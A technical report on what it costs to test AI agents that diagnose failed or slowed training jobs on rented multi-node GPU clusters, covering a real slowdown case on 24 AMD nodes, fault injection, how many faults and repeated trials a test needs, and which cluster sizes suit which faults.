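# What It Costs to Test AI Agents on Rented Multi-Node GPU Clusters

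## Live tests of agents that diagnose failed training runs

Companies train large language models on clusters of hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which work on a single job for weeks. These jobs break often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. Working out why a job has crashed, stalled or slowed takes skilled people a long time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a production platform where escalated failures took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose.

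Some companies now give part of the work of diagnosing training runs to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read files and query databases on their own. Amazon runs such an agent in production, AMD publishes instructions for an agent to follow when diagnosing jobs on its GPUs, and engineers at Meta have described another agent. A live test measures directly how good these agents are by having them work on a real job that has gone wrong on real GPUs. Live tests are rare, partly because each one occupies a large, expensive cluster throughout, even while the agent is only reading.

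### How one job runs on many machines

A node is one server in a cluster, and a node for AI training usually holds eight GPUs. Very fast links connect the GPUs within a node, and a slower network connects the nodes, so engineers divide the work to suit. GPUs in the same node can share the arithmetic of a single layer of the model, which takes constant traffic between them. Across nodes, engineers commonly give each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and its own slice of the training data, and the groups exchange results at the end of each step.

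Every GPU in the job has a number called its rank. AMD's *Creating a Communicator* explains that the ranks of n GPUs run from 0 to n − 1, so a 24-node job with eight GPUs per node has ranks 0 to 191. Engineers also use "rank" to mean the GPU and the process that drives it.

In each training step, every rank computes from its own data how the model's weights ought to change. All copies of the model must make the same change or they will drift apart, so the ranks first add up their results. They do this through a collective operation, a communication step that every rank in the group has to join. The most familiar one is all-reduce. Each of k ranks supplies an array of numbers, and each receives the same array of sums:

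out[i] = in0[i] + in1[i] + … + in(k−1)[i]

The sum is not complete until the last rank has supplied its part, so a step takes at least as long as its slowest rank. If 191 ranks finish their arithmetic in ten seconds and one needs thirteen, the step takes at least thirteen seconds for all 192.

A rank that never joins a collective operation does more damage. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* and AMD's *Collective Operations* both warn that every rank must make the call with the same amount and type of data, or the job may hang, crash or corrupt its data. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, does not check for this mistake, and the ranks that did make the call would wait forever. According to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, the PyTorch training framework therefore adds a watchdog thread that aborts the job when a collective runs too long. The default limit is ten minutes.

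A cluster in this state can look busy. *MaxText-Slurm* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-node job that stopped advancing after 35 hours while every GPU reported 100% use. The stall showed up in the power readings. The GPUs were only running a wait loop, so each drew about 300 watts, compared with about 900 in active training.

Engineers call it a fail-stop fault when a component dies, and a fail-slow fault when it keeps working but badly. A fail-slow fault may produce no error message at all, and it can be costly. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, put the loss from slow spells in one 4,096-GPU job at about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing. (A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, whether it is working or idle.)

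These failures are hard to diagnose because the symptom tends to appear somewhere other than the cause. According to PyTorch, the rank that first reports a timeout rarely caused it. In Meta's fleet, more than 60% of these timeouts began on the CPUs that feed work to the GPUs, for instance when one rank ran out of data and left the training loop an iteration before the rest. Network and hardware problems accounted for 20 to 30%.

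*Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the earliest point at which the ranks stop agreeing. In the paper's example, the error message mentions only an all-reduce. Most ranks are waiting at collective number 812, a handful are still at 811, and one has stopped scheduling collectives. The bug is the condition that let that rank return early from a training step, and no single rank's log would have revealed it.

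### A slow run on 24 AMD nodes

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) follows one real incident from complaint to repair. Job 8308 was training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, on 24 nodes with 192 AMD MI355X GPUs in total. The job was slow, but it had not crashed, hung, or logged any warnings. A user asked the agent "why is 8308 TGS so bad", where TGS stands for tokens per GPU per second, a measure of training speed.

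The agent was a coding assistant, such as Cursor or Claude Code, following a written runbook. It had access to the job's logs and a database where monitoring software had recorded temperature, power draw, network counters and training speed on a common timeline. It first used the logs to confirm that training was still advancing and to extract the speed at each step.

| Steps | Tokens per GPU per second | Against the healthy start |
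|---|---|---|
| 0–96 | about 3,293 | baseline |
| 97–216 | about 2,620 | −20% |
| 217–250 | about 3,288 | recovered |
| 252 onwards | about 2,520 | −23% |

A wrong setting would normally slow a job from its first step, and the slowdown would not stop for 34 steps and then return. This suggested a problem outside the job itself, so the agent checked the database. Most system metrics were normal. The exception was RDMA, which network cards use to move data directly between the memories of different nodes. On four nodes, the cards were retransmitting, or resending data after a failed delivery. The other 20 nodes never retransmitted. Retransmissions on chi2822 showed very large spikes during the first slow period, and chi2834 and chi2882 retransmitted steadily during the second. The agent listed these three nodes and a fourth, chi2835, for exclusion.

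One slow node can keep the rest of a job waiting. Node chi2822 held 8 of the 192 GPUs, about 4% of the job, but its bad spell coincided with a 20% drop in the whole job's speed. By the second spell, the job's output matched that of about 147 healthy GPUs.

The user then swapped out the four nodes and resubmitted the job as number 8309. It ran at 3,287 tokens per GPU per second, 30% faster than the degraded job and within 0.2% of the healthy start. This is good evidence that the problem was among those four nodes. It does not show that all four were faulty, since the rerun removed them together and Huang and Gu match only three of them to a particular slow spell.

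The case also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. All five incidents in the article end in success, several only after repeated analysis and correction. The runbook now includes steps learned from this incident, so an agent that solves it today already has part of the answer.

The agent ran on a login node, the machine through which users enter a cluster, and needed no GPUs to read logs and query the database. It could not start, stop or change jobs; the user did that from a separate session. The test did need GPUs to run job 8308, which produced the fault and left a record of it, and job 8309, which showed that the repair worked.

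### Breaking a job on purpose

AMD's fault occurred on its own, but an evaluator who rents a cluster cannot wait for that to happen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 24-node job would be interrupted about once every 18 days, after using more than 83,000 GPU-hours.

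Instead of waiting for a failure, the evaluator can inject a fault at a known time and place, such as by throttling a network link on one node or making one rank skip a collective. The evaluator then knows the correct answer in advance, which makes the agent simple to grade. Salpekar and colleagues used this method to test a conventional diagnostic tool that had no language model. They injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of training jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs over several days. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the rest.

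That is about as clean a measurement as this field has, but every one of those failures made its job hang, so the figure doesn't cover slowdowns like the one at AMD. Injected faults may also be simpler than natural ones. Huang and Gu warn that several simultaneous problems can make it harder to tell which one caused a failure, and injecting one fault at a time doesn't test how an agent handles that.

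A fault is one distinct failure for the agent to diagnose. An episode is one agent's attempt at one fault, from the start of the job to the release of the nodes. Trials are repeated episodes with the same agent and the same fault. They are necessary because agents do not behave the same way every time. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 120 real bugs from distributed systems, lists nondeterminism among the recurring weaknesses.

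A stand-in is any cheaper substitute for a live test, such as a replay of recorded telemetry, an emulated cluster, a simulator, or a much smaller real cluster. A replay is appealing in the AMD case because the database remains after the job ends, and Huang and colleagues point out that a user can browse it without a live cluster. A second agent could later work on the same problem from the records of job 8308 for the price of its tokens. But it could not collect a measurement that nobody had recorded, or try a repair and see the speed come back.

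Small clusters reproduce some faults but not others, and it is hard to know which in advance. Wen and colleagues report that Amazon's agent traced an out-of-memory crash on eight nodes by reproducing it on one node in about three minutes. The cause depended on the length of the training texts, which a single node can reproduce. By contrast, Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that slowed a job on about 60 nodes but had not appeared in tests on two to four, so an agent tested only on a small cluster would not have encountered it.

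### What one episode costs

The bill for a live test is mostly a product of a few numbers:

cost = (faults × trials × nodes × 8 × hours × price) ÷ utilisation + agent tokens + storage + staff

Faults times trials gives the number of episodes for one agent. Nodes times eight gives the number of GPUs each episode occupies, hours is how long it holds them, and price is the rent for one GPU-hour. The terms in the brackets are multiplied together, so doubling both the trials and the nodes quadruples the cost.

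Utilisation is the share of paid GPU-hours that falls inside usable episodes. It is unrelated to the meter that showed 100% during AMD's hang. Paid time is lost when a node arrives broken, when an injected fault has no effect, or when the rental contract continues after the last episode.

Token costs, the charges for text that the agent's language model reads and writes, rise with the number of episodes. Storage costs cover the logs, metrics and saved model states. Staff must build the faults, watch the cluster and check the grading, and much of that work depends on the number of different faults, regardless of cluster size.

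Take a reference episode of 24 nodes, the size of AMD's job, held for two hours, which is meant to leave time for start-up, the fault, the diagnosis and a rerun. Take also a planning price of $6 per hour for an H100, a widely rented NVIDIA GPU, as a round figure for short-term rental of networked clusters in late 2026. All of these inputs are assumptions. With utilisation at a perfect 100%, the GPU part of the bill is

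24 nodes × 8 GPUs × 2 hours × $6 = $2,304

for 384 GPU-hours. Each minute costs $19.20, and a slow reader costs more than a quick one even if both reach the same answer. If the evaluator has to pay for 480 GPU-hours to obtain those 384 usable ones, utilisation is 80% and the episode costs $2,880. That buys one attempt by one agent at one fault.

Outside evaluators need a cost estimate before they can quote for the work, and academic groups need one for their grant applications. Keeping a training run going is part of AI development, so government institutes that want to know how much of that development agents can take over need an estimate to decide whether this part is worth testing on a cluster. Academic benchmarks have mostly covered tasks that need only cheap computing. Jiang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, test diagnosis at the level of code, and *DDBench* (2026) notes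 that the usual code-repair benchmarks rely on tests that run deterministically in a sandbox, which excludes bugs that need a multi-node cluster to reproduce.

AI labs own their clusters, but testing on them still takes time away from training. Salpekar and colleagues measured how long recovery takes on up to 98,000 GPUs. Some steps varied so much that they would have liked to repeat the experiment, but they did not because runs of that size use too many resources, even for Meta.

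## How many faults and repeated trials the test needs

An agent that diagnoses 10 out of 20 injected faults has a success rate of 50%. It would probably score differently on another 20 faults, and it might well score differently on the same 20 the next day. How much this variation matters depends on the decision the score will be used to make.

A team deciding whether agents deserve a closer look needs only a rough estimate of their success rate, so its test doesn't have to distinguish 40% from 60%. Checking an agent against a threshold takes a larger test. If an operator will let an agent restart jobs unsupervised once it finds the right cause at least half the time, the test has to show clearly whether its rate is above or below 50%. Choosing between two agents usually takes the largest test, because shortlisted agents tend to have similar success rates and both scores have error.

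### Hard faults and bad luck

Suppose the agent makes one attempt at each fault and earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. If its true success rate is p, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and smaller at every other rate, so 50% is the cautious figure to plan with. Averaging over independent faults divides the variance by their number. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of the result:

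standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ faults)

With 100 faults this comes to 5 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, or ±9.8 points here.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For a live test, this population is all the faults of the kind the evaluator cares about, including those nobody had time to build, and the "true" rate is the rate across all of them. No formula can correct for a test set that contains only the faults that were easiest to inject.

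Repeated trials split the variance in two. Faults differ in difficulty: an agent might explain a dead network card 95 times in 100, and a rank that leaves the training loop early only 10 times in 100. The spread of these chances from fault to fault is the between-fault variance. On any one fault the agent also succeeds in some trials and fails in others, and the average size of that variation is the within-fault variance. The two add up to the p(1 − p) of the whole test. Repeating a fault averages out the luck but does not make the fault any more typical, so:

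variance of the success rate = (between + within ÷ trials) ÷ faults

Assume a between-fault variance of 0.15 and a within-fault variance of 0.10, which together make the 0.25 of an agent at 50%.

| Faults | Trials per fault | Episodes | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | ±19 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | ±17 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±8.4 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | ±7.2 |
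| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±5.7 |

Running the same 20 faults five times as often, for 300 episodes in total, narrows the interval by less than two points. Using those 300 episodes to run 300 different faults cuts it to a third. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. For a fixed number of episodes, luck within the runs adds the same uncertainty however the evaluator divides the episodes between faults and trials, so only more faults can narrow the interval. They recommend adding trials only after running out of new tasks.

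It is also easy to go wrong in the analysis by treating repeated trials of the same fault as independent results. With 100 faults and three trials each, treating them as 300 independent results gives ±5.7 points when the correct figure is ±8.4. With 20 faults and 15 trials each, the same mistake gives ±5.7 instead of ±17. Miller warns against it. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula as their standard error, a page before they give the correct split.

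### Is the assumed split realistic?

No one has measured the variance between repeated runs for agents on GPU clusters, so the evidence has to come from other tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools. It scored 44.2%, with a between-question variance of 0.160. They report that 62.9% of the total variance lay between questions, which leaves about 0.094 between runs of the same question. That is very close to the assumption, but GPT-4o was much less stable on the same questions. It scored 6.6%, and 70% of its variance lay between runs of the same question.

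Software repair provides a second check. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for twelve agent set-ups, each run ten times on the same 500 bugs. Across repeated runs of a set-up, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. Because the bugs never changed, all of this variation was due to chance. Multiplying the squared standard deviation (as a fraction) by 500 gives a within-task variance of about 0.11 at the median, with a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.16.

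In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that about 54% of the variance in scores on their four scientific tasks came from repeating an identical configuration, compared with 40% in the worked case here. The two shares are not quite comparable, because the rest of their variance came from changing the agent's configuration rather than from differences in task difficulty.

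The exact split between the two variances has little effect on the margin of error. If the variance between faults and the variance within faults were equal, at 0.125 each, 100 faults with three trials each would give ±8.0 points instead of ±8.4. The 300 single attempts would stay at ±5.7, because the margin depends only on the sum of the variances when each fault is tried once.

A pilot can replace the assumption about between-fault variance with an estimate. The variance of the per-fault averages is too high an estimate because it includes chance variation between trials, so the evaluator has to subtract the within-fault variance divided by the number of trials per fault. In the worked case, three trials per fault would give an apparent between-fault variance of 0.183, when the real one is 0.15. The same effect is visible in the GPT-4o data of Mustahsan and colleagues, where the share of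 variance between questions appeared to be 43% after two trials and settled at 30% after 64.

This kind of luck can persist even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next token. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one agent at this setting that produced identical text for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the directory and fixed the bug. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered it for one agent, its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce noise.

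### What repeats are for

Repeated trials are needed mainly to measure how consistently an agent solves each fault. If only the average success rate mattered, one trial per fault would nearly always be the right choice. Suppose one agent solves half the faults every time and never solves the other half, while another has an even chance on every fault. Both average 50%, but an engineer can learn to trust the first agent with the faults it handles, while the second agent's work needs checking every time.

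The usual measure is pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k trials. Pass^3 is 50% for the first of these agents and 12.5% for the second. The assumed variances lie between these two cases. If difficulties are spread symmetrically around 50%, pass^3 is 35%, and the more optimistic measure, the chance of at least one success in three trials, is 65%.

To estimate pass^k from m trials, of which c succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues count what fraction of all possible groups of k trials contain only successes, and average over the tasks:

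pass^k = average of [C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the agent solves a fault in four of five trials, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three trials contain only successes, so the fault contributes 0.4. Each fault needs at least k trials. With exactly three trials, a fault counts as 1 if the agent solved it every time and as 0 otherwise.

Agents solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of bugs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A stronger agent solved 63.5% on average and 49.1% on all five. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs and 14 in all three.

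Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a score for how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task, rather than how often it succeeds. For each task, the score doubles the observed share of successes, subtracts 1 and squares the result. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. With few trials, the score tends to be too high. It is always 1 with a single trial, and with three trials the worked case would average about 0.73 although its true value is 0.60. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both had the same number of trials.

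### The standard set

The rest of this report uses the standard set as its worked example, which is 100 faults with three trials each, or 300 episodes for one agent. A reference episode takes 384 GPU-hours, so the standard set takes 115,200 GPU-hours.

Using 300 different faults would give better precision, but they would be very hard to collect. *DDBench* contains 60 bugs, after five researchers reviewed every case. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems for agents that repair cloud services. Even 100 distinct training faults, each with a known cause and an injection that reliably works, would be a larger collection than either. Measuring pass^3 requires at least three trials per fault, and the standard set would measure it to about ±9 points.

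Twenty faults with three trials each, a fifth of the episodes in the standard set, would be enough for a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. Showing that an agent beats a threshold with the standard set takes a larger margin than ±8.4 points suggests. An agent whose true rate is exactly 8.4 points above the threshold will score below that rate half the time, and its interval will then include the threshold. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes the threshold, the true rate has to be about 2.8 standard errors above it, which is 12 points. The standard set can therefore usually confirm that a 62% agent beats a 50% threshold, but it will often be too small to confirm that a 55% agent does.

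If only these particular 100 faults matter, for example because they are the incidents one company has had, between-fault variance no longer counts and the interval shrinks to ±3.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues also treat the tasks as fixed when they calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement. Each of those runs covers all 500 tasks, so their calculation doesn't show how many faults a new test needs.

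### Comparing two agents

If both agents attempt the same faults, the evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each fault. A fault that is hard for both agents then lowers each score without changing the difference.

Suppose agent A's true success rate is 10 percentage points higher than agent B's, and the two get different results on 30% of faults, called discordant faults. Then A alone succeeds on 20% of all faults and B alone on 10%. The difference on each fault is +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 if they get the same result. Its average is 0.10 and its variance is 0.30 − 0.10², or 0.29. If the agents were equally good but still disagreed on 30% of faults, the variance would be 0.30.

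A conventional test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so that equal agents trigger a false alarm only 5% of the time. For a real gap to pass that mark in 80% of tests (the test's power), the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

0.10 × √faults = 1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √0.29

This gives about 233 faults with one trial per agent, or 466 episodes. Miller's sample-size formula, which uses 0.29 in both places, gives about 228 faults.

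Without pairing, each agent is tested on its own random set of faults. For agents with success rates of 50% and 60%, the variances sum to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the test needs roughly 385 faults per agent. That makes 770 episodes, 304 more than the paired design needs. The GPUs for a reference episode cost $2,304, so pairing saves about $700,000. It also reduces the number of faults the evaluator has to build from 770 to 233.

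The saving from pairing depends on the agents finding the same faults hard. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on half of all faults and pairing would gain nothing. At 40% disagreement, the number of faults needed rises to about 312. With a within-fault variance of 0.10, even two copies of the same agent would disagree on 20% of faults by chance alone.

Most of the noise in a paired comparison is therefore luck, which repeated trials can average out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this to be typical across many benchmarks and model pairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant gap between two models is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

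Wang's advice to average suits tests where another answer costs almost nothing, but it is less attractive on a cluster. By Miller's formula, moving from one trial to three cuts the number of faults needed for the 10-point comparison from 228 to 123, but raises the number of episodes from 456 to 738. Running the standard set on both agents takes 600 episodes and can detect a gap of about 11 points, or about 17 if the analysis is unpaired.

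A fair comparison also has to keep everything else the same. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's set-up and found that the information it received had the largest effect, larger than the time limit or the size of the model. A runbook like AMD's is this kind of information, so if agent A has a better runbook than agent B, the test compares the runbooks as much as the models.

### The cheapest number of trials

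How far to trade faults against trials is a question of price. Building a fault means designing the failure, checking that the injection produces it, and writing down the correct diagnosis. The evaluator pays this once per fault, and pays for an episode at every trial:

total cost = faults × (cost of a fault + trials × cost of an episode)

For any chosen precision, the variance formula fixes how many faults each number of trials requires. Substituting this into the cost leaves two terms that depend on the number of trials. One is between × trials × cost of an episode, which grows with every repeat. The other is within × cost of a fault ÷ trials, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

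cheapest trials = √(cost of a fault × within ÷ (cost of an episode × between))

Because the episode's price is in the denominator, fewer repeats are justified when episodes are more expensive. Trials come in whole numbers, so it is more practical to work out when adding one is worthwhile. With the assumed variances, two trials are better than one if building a fault costs more than running three episodes, or $6,912 at the reference GPU price. Three trials are the most economical choice only if building a fault costs as much as 9 to 18 episodes, or about $21,000 to $41,000.

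The same $6,912 fault would justify about 14 trials if an episode cost a hundredth as much. So running many repeats can be expensive on a cluster, even though it is sensible for a benchmark that runs on a laptop.

In a paired comparison, repeating trials is slightly more useful relative to adding faults, because luck accounts for more of the noise. Under the assumptions above, two trials per agent are worthwhile when building a fault costs more than running 1.8 episodes. Unless faults are very expensive to build, the third trial in the standard set is worth running only to measure consistency.

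### Faults that are variants of one another

A new fault is more useful than a repeat, but less so if it is only a variation on a fault already tested. An evaluator can easily create such variations in software, for example by throttling the network link on node 3, then on node 17, then by half as much. SREGym has 47 basic kinds of fault, and Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable combinations of a fault with a component. An agent that understands one combination will probably understand many similar ones, so testing on all 3,623 would not supply 3,623 independent pieces of evidence.

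Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the damage on school maths problems that come from templates. A score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates it was 9.2 points, again for 100 problems. The standard approximation is that the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (variants per family − 1) × correlation within a family

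If the standard set had 20 families of five variants, the correlation of 0.74 in Qiu's maths templates would give a design effect of almost 4. The interval would double from ±8.4 to about ±17 points, and the 100 faults would give only as much information as about 25 unrelated ones. For software bugs from the same code repository, Qiu found a correlation of only 0.037, which would barely widen the interval, to ±9.0. A throttled link on a different node is much more like a variant of a maths template than another bug in the same repository, so it is safer to plan with 0.74.

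Miller recommends standard errors that allow for such families, which help when there are many families. With few, the data contain too little information about how families differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, but with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from data outside the test works better. Qiu suggests using a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 families, or the results of earlier systems on the same tasks. In the repository data, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. The results of the first agent to take a live test can thus serve as the pilot for the next agent.

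### Small samples and weak tests

All the intervals so far assume that an average follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this assumption fails for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

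This correction is minor when planning a test of 100 faults with an agent near 50%. Bowyer and colleagues drew true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so their simulations included rates near the ends, where the bell curve is least accurate. If an agent solves 20 faults out of 20, the usual formula gives an interval of ±0, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%, and a simple Bayesian interval has almost the same lower end. Both methods assume independent results, so they fit a test with one trial per fault. With repeated trials, the results for each fault form a small cluster. In the simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

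If a test has too few bugs for its purpose, changing the type of interval won't fix it. DDBench's hardest group has 31 bugs, and each model had one attempt per bug without extra debugging information. The scores of six well-known models spanned 42 points, but the analysis could separate only 6 of the 15 pairs. DDBench presents the wide spread as a strength, because the same models are only 7 points apart on a popular test of ordinary software bugs. A wide spread with few separable pairs is also what a test with low statistical power would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 16 of the 31 bugs and GPT 5.4 solved 13. If they differed on nine bugs, Claude would have solved six of those and GPT three, and nine flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time.

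Other symptoms are easy to look for. The ranking may change between the first and second trials, or when the evaluator leaves out one family of faults. The interval may include values that would lead to opposite decisions. Or the evaluator may have kept adding faults until the result became significant, which makes false alarms more common unless the plan included a rule for stopping early.

A small test can mislead even when its result is significant. With 20 faults and 30% discordant results, a gap has to reach about 24 points to count as significant. If the better agent's true lead is 10 points, the measured gap will usually fall short of that, and any significant lead measured for that agent will be more than twice its true size.

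## How many nodes an episode needs and how long it holds them

How many nodes an episode needs, and for how long, depends on the fault. A rank that skips a collective can hang a two-node job, but a computing error that affects one server in thousands may never appear on a cluster an evaluator could rent.

### Faults that fit on a few nodes

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, uses a conventional tool to diagnose stalled and slow training jobs on clusters of up to 4,000 GPUs. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *CCL-D*) tested its accuracy on only two nodes with 16 GPUs. They caused hangs by freezing a process, making ranks call different collectives, and simulating failures of GPUs and network cards. They caused slowdowns by throttling a GPU, delaying network traffic, and making programs compete for the same resources. Two nodes were enough to produce all six types of fault in their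 classification.

Many production faults can be reproduced on two nodes. Over a year, hangs made up 62% of the slow and hung cases on Ant's clusters. In 71% of those hangs, or 44% of all the cases, a rank never joined a collective or called a different one from its peers. Liu and colleagues attribute almost all watchdog timeouts to mismatched collectives. Typical causes are an early-stopping rule that only one rank evaluates and an error that one rank handles by itself before carrying on. An evaluator can write either into a training script.

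Such a small cluster makes the diagnosis too easy. An agent that guesses which node is faulty will be right half the time on two nodes, a quarter of the time on four, and 4% of the time on 24. Two nodes also leave no healthy majority to compare with. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that groups processes by the code they are executing when a job hangs, then treats the largest groups as healthy and the rest as suspects. If one process froze on one of two nodes, an agent using this method could easily blame the wrong node.

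### Faults that need tens of nodes

Large models often use pipeline parallelism, which places successive stages of the model on different GPUs and passes data from one stage to the next. A slow GPU in a pipeline can be hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues, who built the ARGUS monitoring system at Tencent, describe a job on about 4,000 GPUs in which one GPU typically took 173 milliseconds for work that its peers did in 92 milliseconds. The other stages of its pipeline had to wait for it, which left healthy GPUs idle. A synchronisation at the end of each step then made every GPU's total time nearly equal. None of the three automatic detectors in ARGUS raised an alert, and engineers found the slow GPU by comparing it with GPUs at the same stage of other pipelines.

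An agent can identify a slow pipeline stage by comparing it with stages that do the same work in other copies of the model. A 24-node cluster can hold six copies, each split into four one-node stages, so the agent can compare a slow stage with five others. A four-node cluster can hold only one such copy, and because its stages do different work, it is much harder to tell whether a stage is running slowly or just has more work.

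Slow links raise the same difficulty. In another of Tencent's cases, a job on about 500 GPUs ran steadily but more slowly than engineers expected. Two machines had faulty internal connections, which slowed one communication group. ARGUS detected this only by comparing that group's timings with those of other groups.

The cause of a slowdown is usually confined to a small part of the cluster. Of the 11 fault types Zhou and colleagues list, seven occur within a single server, including an overheated GPU, a pause in the Python program and a stall in data loading. An evaluator can inject these faults on one node but needs the other nodes to produce realistic symptoms.

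Salpekar and colleagues also used jobs of this middle size, with tens of nodes each, for Meta's injection campaign. They injected roughly 1,500 failures, or about 15 to 60 per job. In the rare cases where their tool could not single out one server, it was usually unclear whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. That ambiguity can arise between any two nodes, so they did not need a larger cluster to find it.

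### Faults that need thousands of GPUs

Some faults depend on parts that a small cluster doesn't have. For example, a fault in the links between buildings can't affect a job that fits in one room. In Meta's network, messages between racks take seven times as long as messages within a rack, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long.

Other faults appear only when very many machines do the same thing at once. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how training jobs start at ByteDance. In a job on 1,440 nodes, so many machines requested the same software package together that the server began to limit their requests. Most nodes finished the installation in about six seconds, but some took 90. A similar overload on 252 nodes made the whole job fail before training began.

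Rare hardware faults are even harder to include. Silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong number without reporting an error, accounted for at most 5.5% of the interruptions in Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs. At Meta's overall interruption rate, a 128-node cluster would have one such case about every two months. An evaluator can imitate the result on two nodes by overwriting a number in the model. A GPU that makes mistakes only under certain conditions is much harder to imitate, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the machines responsible.

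A fault that occurred on thousands of GPUs may not need that many to reproduce. In the largest of Tencent's cases, on about 10,000 GPUs, eight slow GPUs held up a group of 32 and, through it, many others. The model had nine pipeline stages and expert groups of 32 GPUs, so one group for each stage takes 288 GPUs, or 36 nodes. A monitoring system had also reported a dead network port on one of the affected nodes, and the operators at first blamed the network. An evaluator could create the same false lead on a much smaller cluster.

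Gu and colleagues give the size of the jobs in which 36 hangs and slowdowns occurred over two months. Sixteen were in jobs of 16 to 128 GPUs, and 29 were in jobs of no more than 1,024. These counts also reflect how many jobs of each size Ant was running, but they suggest that an evaluator can cover most of the ground without renting thousands of GPUs. The estimates here use three cluster sizes:

| Nodes | GPUs | Suitable faults | Chance of guessing the faulty node | Rent per minute at $6 |
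|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | Mismatched collectives, frozen processes, simple crashes | 25% | $3.20 |
| 24 | 192 | Slow links, slow GPUs in pipelines and expert groups | 4% | $19.20 |
| 128 | 1,024 | Network congestion, some start-up overloads | 0.8% | $102.40 |

Even a 128-node test will miss faults that involve several buildings or more than a thousand machines. The size is a compromise between the scale at which such faults appear and what an outside evaluator could plausibly rent.

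### Starting the job

An episode begins with a check that the nodes work, because a broken node would add a second, unplanned fault. Wan and colleagues describe a suitable order, which ByteDance uses after a communication error. It tests the GPUs in each machine, then the connections between those GPUs, then the network links to neighbouring machines. These checks will still miss some faults, since NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's production clusters.

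Li and colleagues measured startup times for more than 28,000 jobs on one ByteDance cluster over a week. Jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes from submission to the first training step, and the slowest took 15 minutes or more. Each node took 20 to 40 seconds to load a package of software, 100 to 300 seconds to install more software and run checks, and 100 to 200 seconds to build the model and load its saved state, called a checkpoint.

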